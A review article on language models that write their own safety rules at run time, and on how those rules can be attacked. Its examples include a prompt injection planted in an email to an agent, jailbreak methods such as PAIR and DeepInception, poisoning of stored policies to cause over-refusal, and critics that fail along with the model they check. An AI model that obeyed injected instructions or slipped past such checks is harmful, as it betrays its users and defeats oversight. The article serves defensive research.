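# Language models that write their own safety rules while running: attacks on the rules and independent checks

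## How a model comes to write its own rules, and where an attacker can interfere

A large language model continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adding it to the end. Companies that build products on such a model put their own text, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. The system prompt sets out how the model should behave, such as answering only banking questions or refusing to help with break-ins. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the application joins the user's words to the system prompt and feeds both to the model as one command.

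A guardrail is any rule or check meant to stop a model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. People write most guardrails in advance, but in some designs the model, or another call to the same kind of model, writes some of them at run time, and the model must then obey them. Such a self-generated rule can fit the task at hand far better than anything a developer wrote months earlier. However, the model often bases its rule on the same text that might lead it into harm.

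### Agents, and a new colleague who needs adding to a chat

The risks are greater when a language model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools such as email, files or payments. The model produces a tool call, a structured line with the tool's name and its arguments, and ordinary software carries out the call. The software then adds the result to the model's input as text, and the model produces the next call. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf.

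Suppose Alice tells her assistant to add "our new colleague" to the company's work chat and to the right channels. She doesn't name the colleague or the channels, because an email from Bob has those details. The assistant has to search the inbox, open Bob's email, learn that the colleague is Dora, invite Dora's address and add her to the channels Bob lists. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses nearly the same task, taken from AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents. An outsider could also send Alice an email with a buried line that tells the assistant to add an outside address to a private channel.

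### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

That buried line is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent may obey as if it came from its user. A jailbreak is a user's own request, worded to make a model give help it is meant to refuse. In the glossary of the US standards institute NIST (2025), a jailbreak is an attack by the system's primary user, while an indirect prompt injection works through control of a resource that the model will read. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) uses "prompt injection" more loosely, counting malicious text from the user as the "direct" kind. Researchers who work on agents mostly mean the indirect kind when they use the term alone.

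A rule that a model derives from Alice's request alone is a sensible defence against a prompt injection in the outsider's email, because Alice is the victim and her request is honest. The same rule does not protect against a jailbreak, where Alice is the attacker and her request should not be trusted as a source of rules.

Prompt injection works because a language model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish instructions from data. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, the screening model may follow it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack in which a database runs a web form's input as a command. Programmers fixed that by making the database treat the input strictly as data, which a language model cannot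 do. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection.

A further difficulty, which Christodorescu and colleagues stress, is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. Bob's email is a set of instructions. Alice wants the assistant to follow Bob's instructions and ignore the outsider's, but the model receives both as text in an inbox.

### Why fixed rules fall short

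Computer security traditionally limits a program with a permission list. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can state in advance what it needs. An agent has no fixed purpose, so the permissions it needs depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user wants it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions.

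Shi, He and colleagues (2025) make the same point with email in *Progent*. An agent has to send a message when the user says "email Alice an update", but sending one could leak the inbox when the user only wants unread mail summarised. A policy loose enough for every task blocks too little, and one that fits a single task is too narrow for any other.

Even a careful fixed rule can block legitimate requests and let attacks through. Xiang and colleagues examine a rule that allows a bank transfer only if the user supplied the recipient and the recipient is allowed to see the payment details. The rule blocks a user who asks the agent to pay a bill when the payee's details are in the attached invoice. It also doesn't check the amount, so when a user wants to pay Joe back for flowers and the agent looks up the price on a web page, an attacker can inflate the payment by planting a higher price there.

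Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tested two fixed rules on 20 file and email tasks. Under a rule against every action that changes anything, the agent finished none of the tasks. Under a rule that forbade only deletion, it finished about 12 on average, but the rule did not stop it from following instructions in a planted email to forward mail. They write that a security expert would ideally draw up a new policy for each situation. But no one can employ enough experts to do that, and users who are asked to confirm every step get tired and approve actions carelessly. They use a language model as the "next-best proxy" for the expert.

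In the chat example, the ideal rule would let the assistant read only Bob's message, invite only the person it names, and add her only to the channels it lists. Xiang and colleagues point out that the system may not have the username or the channels at the start of the task. So either the first rule is loose enough to cover any colleague and any channel, or something must tighten it after the assistant has read the email. In the second case, the inbox's contents can shape the rule that is supposed to guard against them.

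### What a rule can look like

In the strict sense a policy is a function. It takes the action an agent proposes, together with the history of what the agent has done and seen so far, and returns allow or deny:

π(aₜ, hₜ₋₁) ∈ {allow, deny}

Here aₜ is the proposed tool call at step t, including its arguments, and hₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier steps. Xiang and colleagues use an equivalent definition, a yes-or-no test over steps and execution histories. The history matters because an invitation to Dora's address is suspicious unless the assistant has already opened Bob's email.

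Models also write looser rules than this. Five kinds of self-generated rule recur in the research, and the table shows how each might look in Alice's case.

| Kind of rule | What the model writes | In the chat example | What applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Objections to its own draft, then a revision | "This draft invites an address Bob never mentioned" | The model, as it revises |
| Guideline | Safety advice for the request, before it answers | "Check that the invitee is the person Bob names" | The model, as it answers |
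| Corrected specification | An amended version of its instructions | "Add anyone the emails mention" becomes "add only the colleague Alice means" | The model, under the new text |
| Task policy | Conditions on tool calls for one task | Invitations allowed to one address only | Usually program code |
| Stored rule | A lesson from a past failure, kept for later tasks | "Do not follow membership changes that come from untrusted messages" | The model, with the rule in its prompt |

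Only the task policy is strictly a policy. The other four are prose, so a model must read them and apply them to the case before they produce an allow or a deny. Even a good guideline can therefore fail because the model misreads or misapplies it, a risk that a good task policy does not have.

### Four jobs, and how many of them one model holds

Self-written rules involve four jobs: writing a rule, approving it, enforcing it, and judging afterwards whether the outcome was harmful. Xiang and colleagues give the first three to separate components: an orchestrator that drafts the plan and the policy, an approver that reviews them, and an enforcer that checks each action. The fourth job matters most for stored rules. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), a judge reads the full record of each finished task, and its verdict determines whether the system learns a new rule.

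A single model can write a guideline, accept it, follow it and check the result. This is circular, and an input that misleads the model when it writes the guideline may well mislead it at the other three steps. This is called shared failure, an error that both a model and its checker make because the same input misleads both.

Splitting the jobs among separate calls to a model helps less than it might seem. Le and colleagues run their agent and their judge as separate calls to the same base model. The judge starts without the agent's accumulated instructions, but it still reads the tool results, which contain whatever the attacker planted. How much the split helps depends on whether the attacker's text reaches each job and how similar the models that read it are.

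Using ordinary program code to enforce the rules, known as deterministic enforcement, removes one point of attack because the wording of an email can't change how code applies a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a model that correctly denies forbidden actions 99% of the time leaves 1% that attackers will search for. But code enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian's design in which a model writes the policy and code enforces it. The paper argues that the design implicitly assumes that the policy writer is safe, which undermines its guarantees. "Implicitly" is a little unfair, since Tsai and Bagdasarian list the policy generator among the things they trust, but the objection still holds.

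When a person gives the approval, the quality of the check depends on whether they read what they approve. The Frontier Model Forum brief warns that users who click through approval prompts create an illusion of oversight.

### Three ways in, three ways to fail

An attacker may influence a self-generated rule through the request, the content an agent reads, or the record of past episodes. Le and colleagues' formal threat model covers the first two. The adversary may alter the user's query, which covers jailbreaks, or the environment, which covers prompt injection. In Alice's office, the attack comes through the request if Alice herself wants an outsider in the private channel and disguises this as routine onboarding. It comes through the content if the attack is in the outsider's email.

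An attacker can also use the record of past episodes, a subtler method that works only if the defence keeps a policy memory, a store of rules it has learned and reuses. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, show that the attacker needs only one successful injection and doesn't have to break into the store. The defence correctly marks that episode as harmful and stores a lesson from it, which the attacker has influenced by choosing the episode.

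Designers respond by separating out trusted context, the information they assume an attacker cannot alter. They have to judge what to include in it. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address could in principle carry malicious instructions, since the format allows long strings, but that a policy writer given the company's addresses will write a much more precise policy.

A successful attack has one of three results. The rule may be too loose, so that the outsider's address counts as a permissible invitee. It may be too tight, so that after one bad experience with invitations the defence treats them all as dangerous and Dora is never invited. Or the rule may be sound but the model ignores it, which can happen wherever a model does the enforcing. Noor and Jiang treat an overly tight rule, which is easy to mistake for caution, as the attacker's whole aim, because it stops the assistant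 from doing a class of legitimate work while leaving its defence against injection intact.

### How researchers keep score

Three measures match these failures reasonably well. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the defended system completes. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking legitimate requests. None of these measures means much alone. As Le and colleagues observe, a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but its utility is also zero.

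The usual test for prompt injection is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 user tasks across four simulated environments (office work, the chat program Slack, travel booking and banking). Each environment also has a list of attacker goals, such as sending a security code to a stranger, and places where an attacker could plausibly plant text. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so Slack's 21 tasks and 5 goals make 105 cases. The four environments together make 629. The collection has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

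Program code scores each run by inspecting the final state of the simulated mailbox or bank account and checking whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a model as judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. They also report utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent finishes the user's task correctly and does nothing the attacker wanted.

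An average over 97 tasks can hide the effect of a rule that blocks only one kind of action. Noor and Jiang therefore score five legitimate Slack membership and invitation tasks, where they expect over-refusal, separately from four unrelated tasks.

For jailbreaks the standard collection is HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*. It contains 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse, 400 of them in text alone and 110 involving images. They range over seven subjects, among them cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Some stand alone, and 100 come with a passage of context that makes the request more specific and harder to satisfy with a search engine. For a behaviour y, a model f and N attack prompts x₁ to x_N, the attack success rate is

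ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. For most behaviours that classifier is itself a language model, so HarmBench scores carry some of the judge's errors in a way that AgentDojo scores do not. Small choices matter too: with the cruder scoring of earlier work, Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answer alone could shift the rate by up to 30%. And since every item is a request to refuse, HarmBench cannot detect over-refusal. Researchers have to pair it with a test of legitimate requests.

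A low attack success rate doesn't show that a rule works unless the same model's rate without any defence is also given, because the model may resist the attacks on its own. In tests by Le and colleagues, 49% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, when it had no defence. Two other open models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, already resisted fixed attacks so well that the researchers left them out of that comparison.

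An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with a particular defence in mind, and its success rate can be very different from that of plain requests. Le and colleagues put Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens for harmful content, in front of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On HarmBench's plain requests, attack success fell from about 26% to under 3%. Then they ran AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that rewrites its prompts based on the answers it gets. It succeeded 98% of the time without the guard and 97.9% with it.

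## Models that criticise and revise their own answers

A critique of its own draft is about the simplest rule a model can write for itself. In the best-known version, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used such critiques to train a harmless assistant.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues started with a model they had trained only to be helpful, so it would assist with nearly anything. They gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to bait a model into harmful replies. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.

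The researchers then add a fixed instruction to identify ways in which the model's last answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers then add a fixed instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model produces a refusal that warns of legal trouble. They can repeat this process several times on the same answer, each time using a principle drawn at random from a short list.

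That list is the "constitution". People wrote it, and it had only about ten principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. The model wrote the critiques but didn't decide what counted as harm.

After the loop, the researchers discarded the drafts and critiques, paired each original prompt with its final revision, and trained a model on the pairs. In a further stage, a model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the researchers used its judgments as a training signal. The researchers found that writing a critique first produced less harmful revisions than revising directly, and that extra rounds reduced harm further.

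In the original method, the loop produced training data, and the finished assistant didn't need to criticise anything while it talked to users. A critique that misses something does much less harm during training, where it produces one bad example among many, than at run time, where it lets an attacker get a harmful answer. The crowdworkers were also trying to get a harmful draft, and had no reason to interfere with the critique that came after it.

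### The loop moves to run time

Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, used a language model to check answers but not to revise them. They passed each finished answer to a second model call, which had to classify it as harmful or not harmful. The second call could use the same model that wrote the answer. It didn't include the user's request, so the attacker's wording reached the second call only if the answer repeated it.

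The test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers each from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model caught 98% of its own harmful answers. The rate of false alarms depended on the order of the prompt. When the question "is this harmful?" came before the answer, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet. When the question came after the answer, it flagged 9%.

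The paper's headline claim that self-examination cuts attack success to "virtually 0" is too strong, because nobody attacked the filter. The 98% figure is for recognising blatant harm that no one is trying to hide. The researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2 for the test, and they could not get the one automated search attack they tried to work.

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that the evaluating model can be attacked, but reports that self-evaluation was still the strongest defence available at the time, even under attack. In its tests, attackers could get past Llama Guard and commercial moderation services by adding strings of text to a request, but self-evaluation remained effective.

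Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, brought back the rewriting step, which filters lack because they can only block an answer. When an answer was harmful, the model wrote feedback on it and then a new version, and could repeat this until the answer was safe. They tested the method on Zephyr and Starling, two small open models with little safety training, using 619 jailbreak prompts collected from earlier papers, an online community and automated searches. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time against Zephyr and 74% against Starling. One round of refinement reduced these rates to 5% and 2%.

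Most of the remaining failures happened during the rewrite. The model's feedback was often correct, but it had to reread the original request to rewrite the answer, and it followed the attacker's instructions again. Kim and colleagues reduced this by wrapping the request and the draft in JSON so that the model would treat them as material to edit. That cut the attack success rate after one round to 1.8% for Zephyr and 0.5% for Starling. They borrowed the idea from jailbreaks that use similar formatting to draw a model's attention away from a harmful request.

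These results are less impressive than they look because an outside classifier, not the models, chose which answers to refine. The same classifier scored the outcome, so a harmful answer that it missed would skip refinement and then count as safe. The classifier was about 96% accurate on a standard test set, so an attack success rate of 0.5% is well below its error rate of about 4%.

Kim and colleagues also had to help the models with the critique. They noticed that a model without safety training might judge a harmful draft acceptable because it did what the user wanted, so they started the model's feedback with a phrase that presupposes a problem. This works if something else has already established that the answer is harmful. A model that had to criticise every answer this way would presumably find fault with harmless ones too.

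### Answer-Then-Check

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to draft and check their answers within a single reply, a method they call Answer-Then-Check. The model first summarises, in one to five sentences, the answer it would naturally give, even if the request is harmful. It then analyses that summary against a safety policy. Finally, it either answers or refuses, and the user sees only this last part.

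As in Constitutional AI, the standard comes from outside the model. Here it is a policy listing 14 hazards, such as violent crime and privacy violations, and the model works out how the policy applies to its plan. To teach this, the researchers built about 80,000 examples. For the harmful requests, a model without safety training wrote the answer an attacker would want, and other models condensed that answer and explained which part of the policy it broke. Training on about 500 examples worked nearly as well as training on the full set.

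Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were trained. A stronger version added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for safe plans, safe final answers and not refusing harmless requests.

The main test used 313 harmful requests, each in plain form and in seven disguised forms. Averaged over all eight forms, attack success against Llama fell from 50% to 9.5% after the basic training, and to 0.7% with reinforcement learning. The 0.7% figure may be too low, because Llama Guard both scored the results and supplied the safety reward in the reinforcement learning. But two other scoring models also gave rates below 2%.

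The hardest of several adaptive attacks was PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt after each reply. It succeeded 74% of the time against the original Llama, 30% after the basic training and 3% after reinforcement learning. The choice of judge matters, since the rate after basic training was only 10% according to HarmBench's classifier.

These attacks search for any prompt that yields a harmful final answer, so they test the check to some extent, but they were not designed to make a harmful plan look safe. Cao and colleagues came closer to doing that with an attack that imitated the check's format. Combined with one set of jailbreaks, it raised the success rate against the basic version from 10% to 22%. They suggest that a developer could reject messages containing the check's special markers, which seems right for this attack.

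The method made Llama safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the original Llama refused 6.4%, the method's basic version 2.8% and its reinforcement-learning version 0.8%. STAIR-DPO, a rival method that also trains models to reason about safety, refused 36%, including a request about how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom.

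Llama's average score on maths, coding and general knowledge fell from about 62% to 58% with reinforcement learning. The basic version of Qwen took a third longer on ordinary maths problems, although it was much faster on harmful requests because refusals are short. A variant that skips the check on ordinary questions removed most of the delay.

### Progressive Self-Reflection

Answer-Then-Check judges a plan before the answer exists. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, check the answer while the model is writing it, and they don't retrain the model. Every 32 tokens the software pauses and adds a short line that leads the model to label the text so far as "harmless" or "harmful". Generation continues only if

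P("harmless" | text so far) ≥ P("harmful" | text so far)

where both probabilities are the model's own predictions for the next word. Otherwise the software deletes everything after the last checkpoint that passed, and the model tries again from there. The method is called Progressive Self-Reflection, and a developer can choose how many checks to run.

It works very well against some attacks. On HExPHI, a benchmark used to test attempts to start the model off on a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 77% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44% to 3% for Qwen2.5 7B when the checks continued to the end of the answer. The success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts by a process like natural selection, fell from 73% to zero against Llama.

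Other attacks mostly still worked. CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a coding task with encrypted text, succeeded 61% of the time against Llama, down from 96%. A set of attacks built on language games succeeded against Qwen 85% of the time. Phan and colleagues explain in their limitations section that the method catches only what the underlying model recognises as harmful.

The self-check also stopped only some PAIR attacks. Their success rate fell from 29% to 18% against Llama, and from about 26% to 21% against a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. PAIR and some of the other attacks refine their prompts against a target model, but the paper reports no attack designed to evade the self-check. Its figures therefore don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about the check and tried to evade it.

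The results also don't settle the question of over-refusal. Scores on maths problems, exam questions and summaries barely changed, but these tasks don't resemble dangerous requests, and the paper includes no test of over-refusal such as XSTest. It is also questionable whether some of the remaining "harmful" requests were harmful. One asked about using tax shelters to reduce taxable income, and the model answered with advice about retirement accounts.

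Three attacks appear in both papers with the same Llama model:

| Attack success | Answer-Then-Check: before | After basic training | With reinforcement learning | Progressive Self-Reflection: before | With checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 74% | 30% | 3% | 29% | 18% |
| ReNeLLM (rewrites the request and nests it in another task) | 34% | 12% | 0.3% | 80% | 24% |
| DeepInception (nests the request in layers of fiction) | 48% | 0.6% | 0% | 87% | 29% |

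The improvement within each paper is more informative than any comparison between the two. PAIR succeeded against the undefended model 74% of the time in one paper and 29% in the other, so the strength of the attacks or the strictness of the judges must have differed.

Repeated checks also slow the model down, since each pause takes computation. Phan and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict how many checks a request needs. With this network, Llama let through 8% of one set of attacks and took about 4,000 seconds on a batch of harmless summaries. With a single fixed check for every request, it let through 10% and took about 4,800 seconds.

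### Why an answer can be easier to judge than a request

A good argument for self-critique is that a jailbreak can disguise a harmful request, perhaps as a story or a piece of code, but an answer useful to the attacker still has to contain the harmful material. Cao and colleagues argue that the intent may be well hidden in the request and become plain once the model starts to answer. For example, a model that can't tell what a convoluted pirate story is really about may still recognise instructions for sabotaging an aircraft in its own answer.

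Cao and colleagues tested fairly directly whether it is easier for a model to judge its intended answer than to judge the request. They compared their method with OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. They built their own version of Deliberative Alignment from the same requests as their training set, so the main difference was whether the model analysed the request or its intended answer. The version that examined the request let through 15% of one set of jailbreaks and 4.5% of another, while the version that examined the answer let through 10% and 3.2%. Both refused the same share of XSTest's harmless requests. Judging the answer therefore seems easier, though the advantage is modest.

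Phan and colleagues plotted the probability that models gave to "harmful" over many answers, and found that it sharply separated harmful text from harmless text. Even a version of Llama without the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests did reasonably well at telling them apart. This suggests that models are often able to recognise their own harmful answers, and may only need a prompt to do so.

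The two papers disagree about whether a prompt is enough. Cao and colleagues say that safety training is necessary, partly because two advanced reasoning models that were only told to reflect on safety did worse than Cao's method. But that instruction told the models to consider whether the user's *input* broke the rules, so the result doesn't show how they would do if asked to plan an answer and check the plan. Phan and colleagues got large improvements without retraining, so the case for training looks weaker than Cao's paper suggests.

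### Shared failure

Whether a critic is worth having depends on how often it misses the attacks that have already fooled the answering model. The chance that a harmful answer gets out is

P(harm) = P(answerer fooled) × P(critic misses, given that the answerer was fooled)

How much a critic helps depends on how often it misses the attacks that fooled the answerer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of attacks fool the answerer and the critic independently misses 20% of harmful answers. Then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks get through. But if the critic is the same model reading much the same text, the errors may not be independent, and it might miss 90% of the attacks that fooled the answerer. Then 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% get through, only slightly fewer than the 20% that would get through without a critic.

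Attackers can usually try more than once. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 34% in the first case (1 − 0.96¹⁰) and about 86% in the second (1 − 0.82¹⁰). These figures understate the risk, because a real attacker learns from each failure.

The relevant measure of this is a critic's accuracy on answers that come from successful attacks. Its overall accuracy reveals very little, because the critic in the second case could still catch 98% of a collection of obviously harmful answers, as the models tested by Phute and colleagues did.

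Cao and colleagues' results contain a real example, though their paper doesn't point it out. They used Llama Guard both as a rival defence and as a scorer. As a defence, it read each answer with the disguised request, the only version a real filter would have. When scoring, it read the answer with the attacker's original, plain request.

On a set of jailbreaks that PAIR had developed against another company's model, Llama Guard, acting as the scorer, rated 65% of the undefended Llama's answers harmful. When Llama Guard also acted as the filter, 54% of the attacks still succeeded, so it let through about five in six of the answers it rated harmful when it could see the plain request. Against DeepInception, the same filter cut attack success from 48% to 2%, missing only about one in twenty. Its miss rate was close to the pessimistic invented figure for the PAIR jailbreaks and far below the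 optimistic one for DeepInception. Llama Guard is a separate model from the one it was guarding, so using a separate critic does not solve the problem if the attacker's wording reaches it.

The check inside Answer-Then-Check had a milder form of the same problem. It never passed a harmful plan on plain harmful requests, but it did on 8% of prompts that used the jailbreaks PAIR had developed against the other model. The average over four kinds of prompt was 2.4%. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that the check is reliable. But these are shares of all prompts, including many whose plans weren't harmful, so the check must have missed a larger share of the harmful plans. The attacks also hadn't been tuned to the model being tested.

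They also found that attacks which got past the check tended to beat other defences too, and concluded that such cases are simply hard to catch. That may well be true, but it also means that different defences tend to miss the same attacks, so combining them would help less than multiplying their miss rates suggests.

In October 2025 the security firm HiddenLayer reported a related weakness in Guardrails, OpenAI's toolkit for screening a model's inputs and outputs. If the model that answers and the model that judges are of the same kind, an attacker can fool both together.

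### Preferring one's own work

A model may also overrate its own work when no one is attacking it. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and reported that they preferred their own output to better work by humans. This finding concerns quality rather than safety, and a model that overrates its essays could still identify dangerous instructions it had written. But a critique-and-revise loop depends on the model's ability to detect flaws in its draft, and Epoch also found that the models relied on their first attempts on research tasks.

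The older figures from Phute and colleagues may show something similar. Llama 2 wrongly flagged 9% of its own harmless answers and 38% of GPT-3.5's. It may have been less likely to flag text that resembled its own, or GPT-3.5's answers may just have looked more suspicious. It's hard to tell from 50 harmless answers per model.

### When the harm is in an action

All of these experiments concern jailbreaks, where a critic can often find the harm by reading the answer. But an agent's harmful action may look ordinary. In Alice's office, for example, the critic might have to check an invitation that adds an email address to a private channel. The invitation doesn't show whether the address belongs to Dora or the outsider. To find out, the critic has to read the inbox, which also contains the outsider's instructions.

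## Models that write safety guidelines before they answer

A critic has to read the attacker's message, or an answer influenced by it, before objecting. A model can instead write its rule before the request arrives, so the request can't influence the wording, but the rule then has to cover attacks the model hasn't seen.

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SGASA. When developers notice a new style of jailbreak, such as harmful requests presented as teaching material, they collect a few of these requests, add some harmless ones that look similar, and label which are which. The model then carries out nearly all the remaining steps.

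### From seed examples to a guideline

A handful of seed examples is too few to show where a guideline goes wrong, so the model writes more prompts like them. It checks several times whether each new prompt is harmful, and keeps the prompt only if most of the checks agree with the intended label. The researchers take 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from this pool to find errors, and another 100 of each to choose between guidelines.

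The model drafts a guideline from the seeds, following instructions to write a test that will work on new prompts and is based on the user's intent, whether there is a real target, and how usable the answer would be. The model then applies the draft to the first set of prompts, starting each reply with a tag that means either "refuse" or "answer". It gets back up to eight harmful prompts that it failed to refuse and up to eight harmless ones that it refused, and rewrites the whole guideline to fix these mistakes. It does this four times, producing five versions including the first draft.

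The version with the best score on the second set of prompts wins. For a guideline g, the score is

q(g) = ½ × (share of harmful prompts refused under g + share of harmless prompts answered under g)

A guideline that refuses everything scores only 50%, and so does one that answers everything.

In the step Wang and colleagues call self-evaluation, the model applies its guideline, and the score comes from comparing the resulting tags with the labels. This is much less circular than asking the model to judge its own guideline. The researchers tested three sizes of model on two collections of jailbreaks. In five of the six cases, the chosen version was also the best of the five on separate test prompts, with GPT-4o as the main judge. The choice mattered because later revisions were not always better than earlier ones.

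The weak point is the pool of extra prompts. The model discards any new harmful prompt that it fails to recognise as harmful, so it revises and chooses its guideline using attacks that it can already recognise when asked. This is a form of shared failure, and only the labelled seeds protect against it. The seeds are also attack text, which the model reads in full while it writes the guideline. An attacker who got prompts into the seed collection might be able to influence the guideline for every later user, and Wang and colleagues report no test of this.

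### Against text that people wrote

A much less demanding defence is a sentence or two written by a person. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put one reminder before each user's message and another after it, telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. Despite the name, people wrote the self-reminders, which were the same for every request.

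Xie and colleagues tested the reminder against 58 jailbreaks, mostly built around an invented persona that has no rules, and combined each with ten malicious instructions. Attack success fell from 67% to 19% against GPT-3.5 and from 20% to under 5% against GPT-4. It fell only from 87% to 70% against Vicuna, an open model whose makers had put little emphasis on safety. They infer that a reminder can only remind a model of values it has already learned, which seems right. They also tried two adaptive attacks that told ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's message, and the defence mostly still worked.

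As early as 2023, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT draft five safety reminders and used GPT-4 to improve them on a training set of jailbreaks. Every draft reduced attack success, and the improved version reduced it substantially.

Wang and colleagues compared their guidelines with a short safety prompt adapted from the self-reminder and a longer prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025. They used three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At this stage they did no training and only placed each text in the model's context. Each score in the table is the average of how often the model avoided an unsafe answer to a harmful request and how often it answered a harmless one. WildJailbreak contains many styles of disguise, while MaliciousEducator contains harmful requests presented as education.

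| Model | Test | No added text | Safety prompt | OpenAI policy | Own guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | WildJailbreak | 71% | 83% | 86% | 78% |
| 4B | MaliciousEducator | 57% | 72% | 80% | 73% |
| 8B | WildJailbreak | 73% | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| 8B | MaliciousEducator | 53% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 74% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| 14B | MaliciousEducator | 49% | 78% | 88% | 94% |

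The smallest model would have done better with OpenAI's text than with its own, but the two larger models did better with their own, and the improvement didn't come from refusing more. On MaliciousEducator, the share of harmful requests that the 8B model handled safely rose from 7% to 93%, and the model still answered every harmless one.

Some of the differences are small, such as the 14B model's lead of 1.5 points over OpenAI's policy on WildJailbreak. The comparison also favours the guideline, because its author had seen labelled examples of the style of attack used in the test. The human-written texts were general, and OpenAI wrote its usage policies to tell customers what they may not do, not to instruct a model. A fairer comparison is with a baseline that puts worked examples in the prompt instead of a rule. On MaliciousEducator, the better version of this baseline reached 91% for the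 8B model and 74% for the 14B model, against 97% and 94% for the guidelines. Turning examples into a rule therefore seems to help, at least for the larger models.

### Writing a guideline and using one

The 4B model's poor result could mean that it wrote a bad guideline or that it couldn't follow a good one. Wang and colleagues separated the two by having each model answer under guidelines written by the others. If s(w, r) is the score when model r responds under the guideline that model w wrote, then

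writing skill of w = average of s(w, r) over all responding models r

using skill of r = average of s(w, r) over all writing models w

Larger models were better at using guidelines, but not at writing them. Scores for using guidelines rose from 87% for the smallest model to 92% for the largest on WildJailbreak, and from 78% to 90% on MaliciousEducator. The 8B model wrote the best guidelines for both collections. They scored 95% on WildJailbreak and 92% on MaliciousEducator, compared with 92% and 86% for the 14B model's. The 4B model's main problem was writing guidelines. When it used the 8B model's guideline, its score on WildJailbreak rose from 78% to 93%, well above its score with OpenAI's policy.

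The wording of the guidelines suggests why. The 4B model's guideline called for a normal response to clearly fictional prompts, with a caution about blurring fiction and reality. Many jailbreaks present a harmful request as fiction, so attackers can exploit this rule. The 14B model's guideline included a warning that fiction could enable harm but made an exception for fiction with "critical reflection or ethical grounding", which an attacker can also supply. The 8B model's guideline required it to refuse certain requests even in a fictional setting.

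Wang and colleagues checked all 15 guidelines for each collection for the same pattern. GPT-4o rated how far each guideline depended on the content of a request, ruled out exceptions based on how a request was framed, and drew a clear line. The ratings correlated strongly with how well the guidelines worked (0.78 on WildJailbreak and 0.94 on MaliciousEducator). This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o also judged most of the answers, and the 15 guidelines are successive drafts by only three models.

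If writing guidelines and using them are separate skills, a developer can choose the model that writes the best ones and give its guideline to every other model. A person can also read the guideline before any model uses it, because there is only one and it is written in advance. A reviewer would probably catch a mistake such as an exception for anything "clearly fictional".

### Training the guideline into the model

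SGASA has an optional later step that removes the need to provide the guideline each time. The model answers prompts with the guideline provided, and the researchers keep the answers that correctly refuse or help. They then fine-tune the model to give those answers without the guideline. They can train it further on pairs of its own right and wrong answers.

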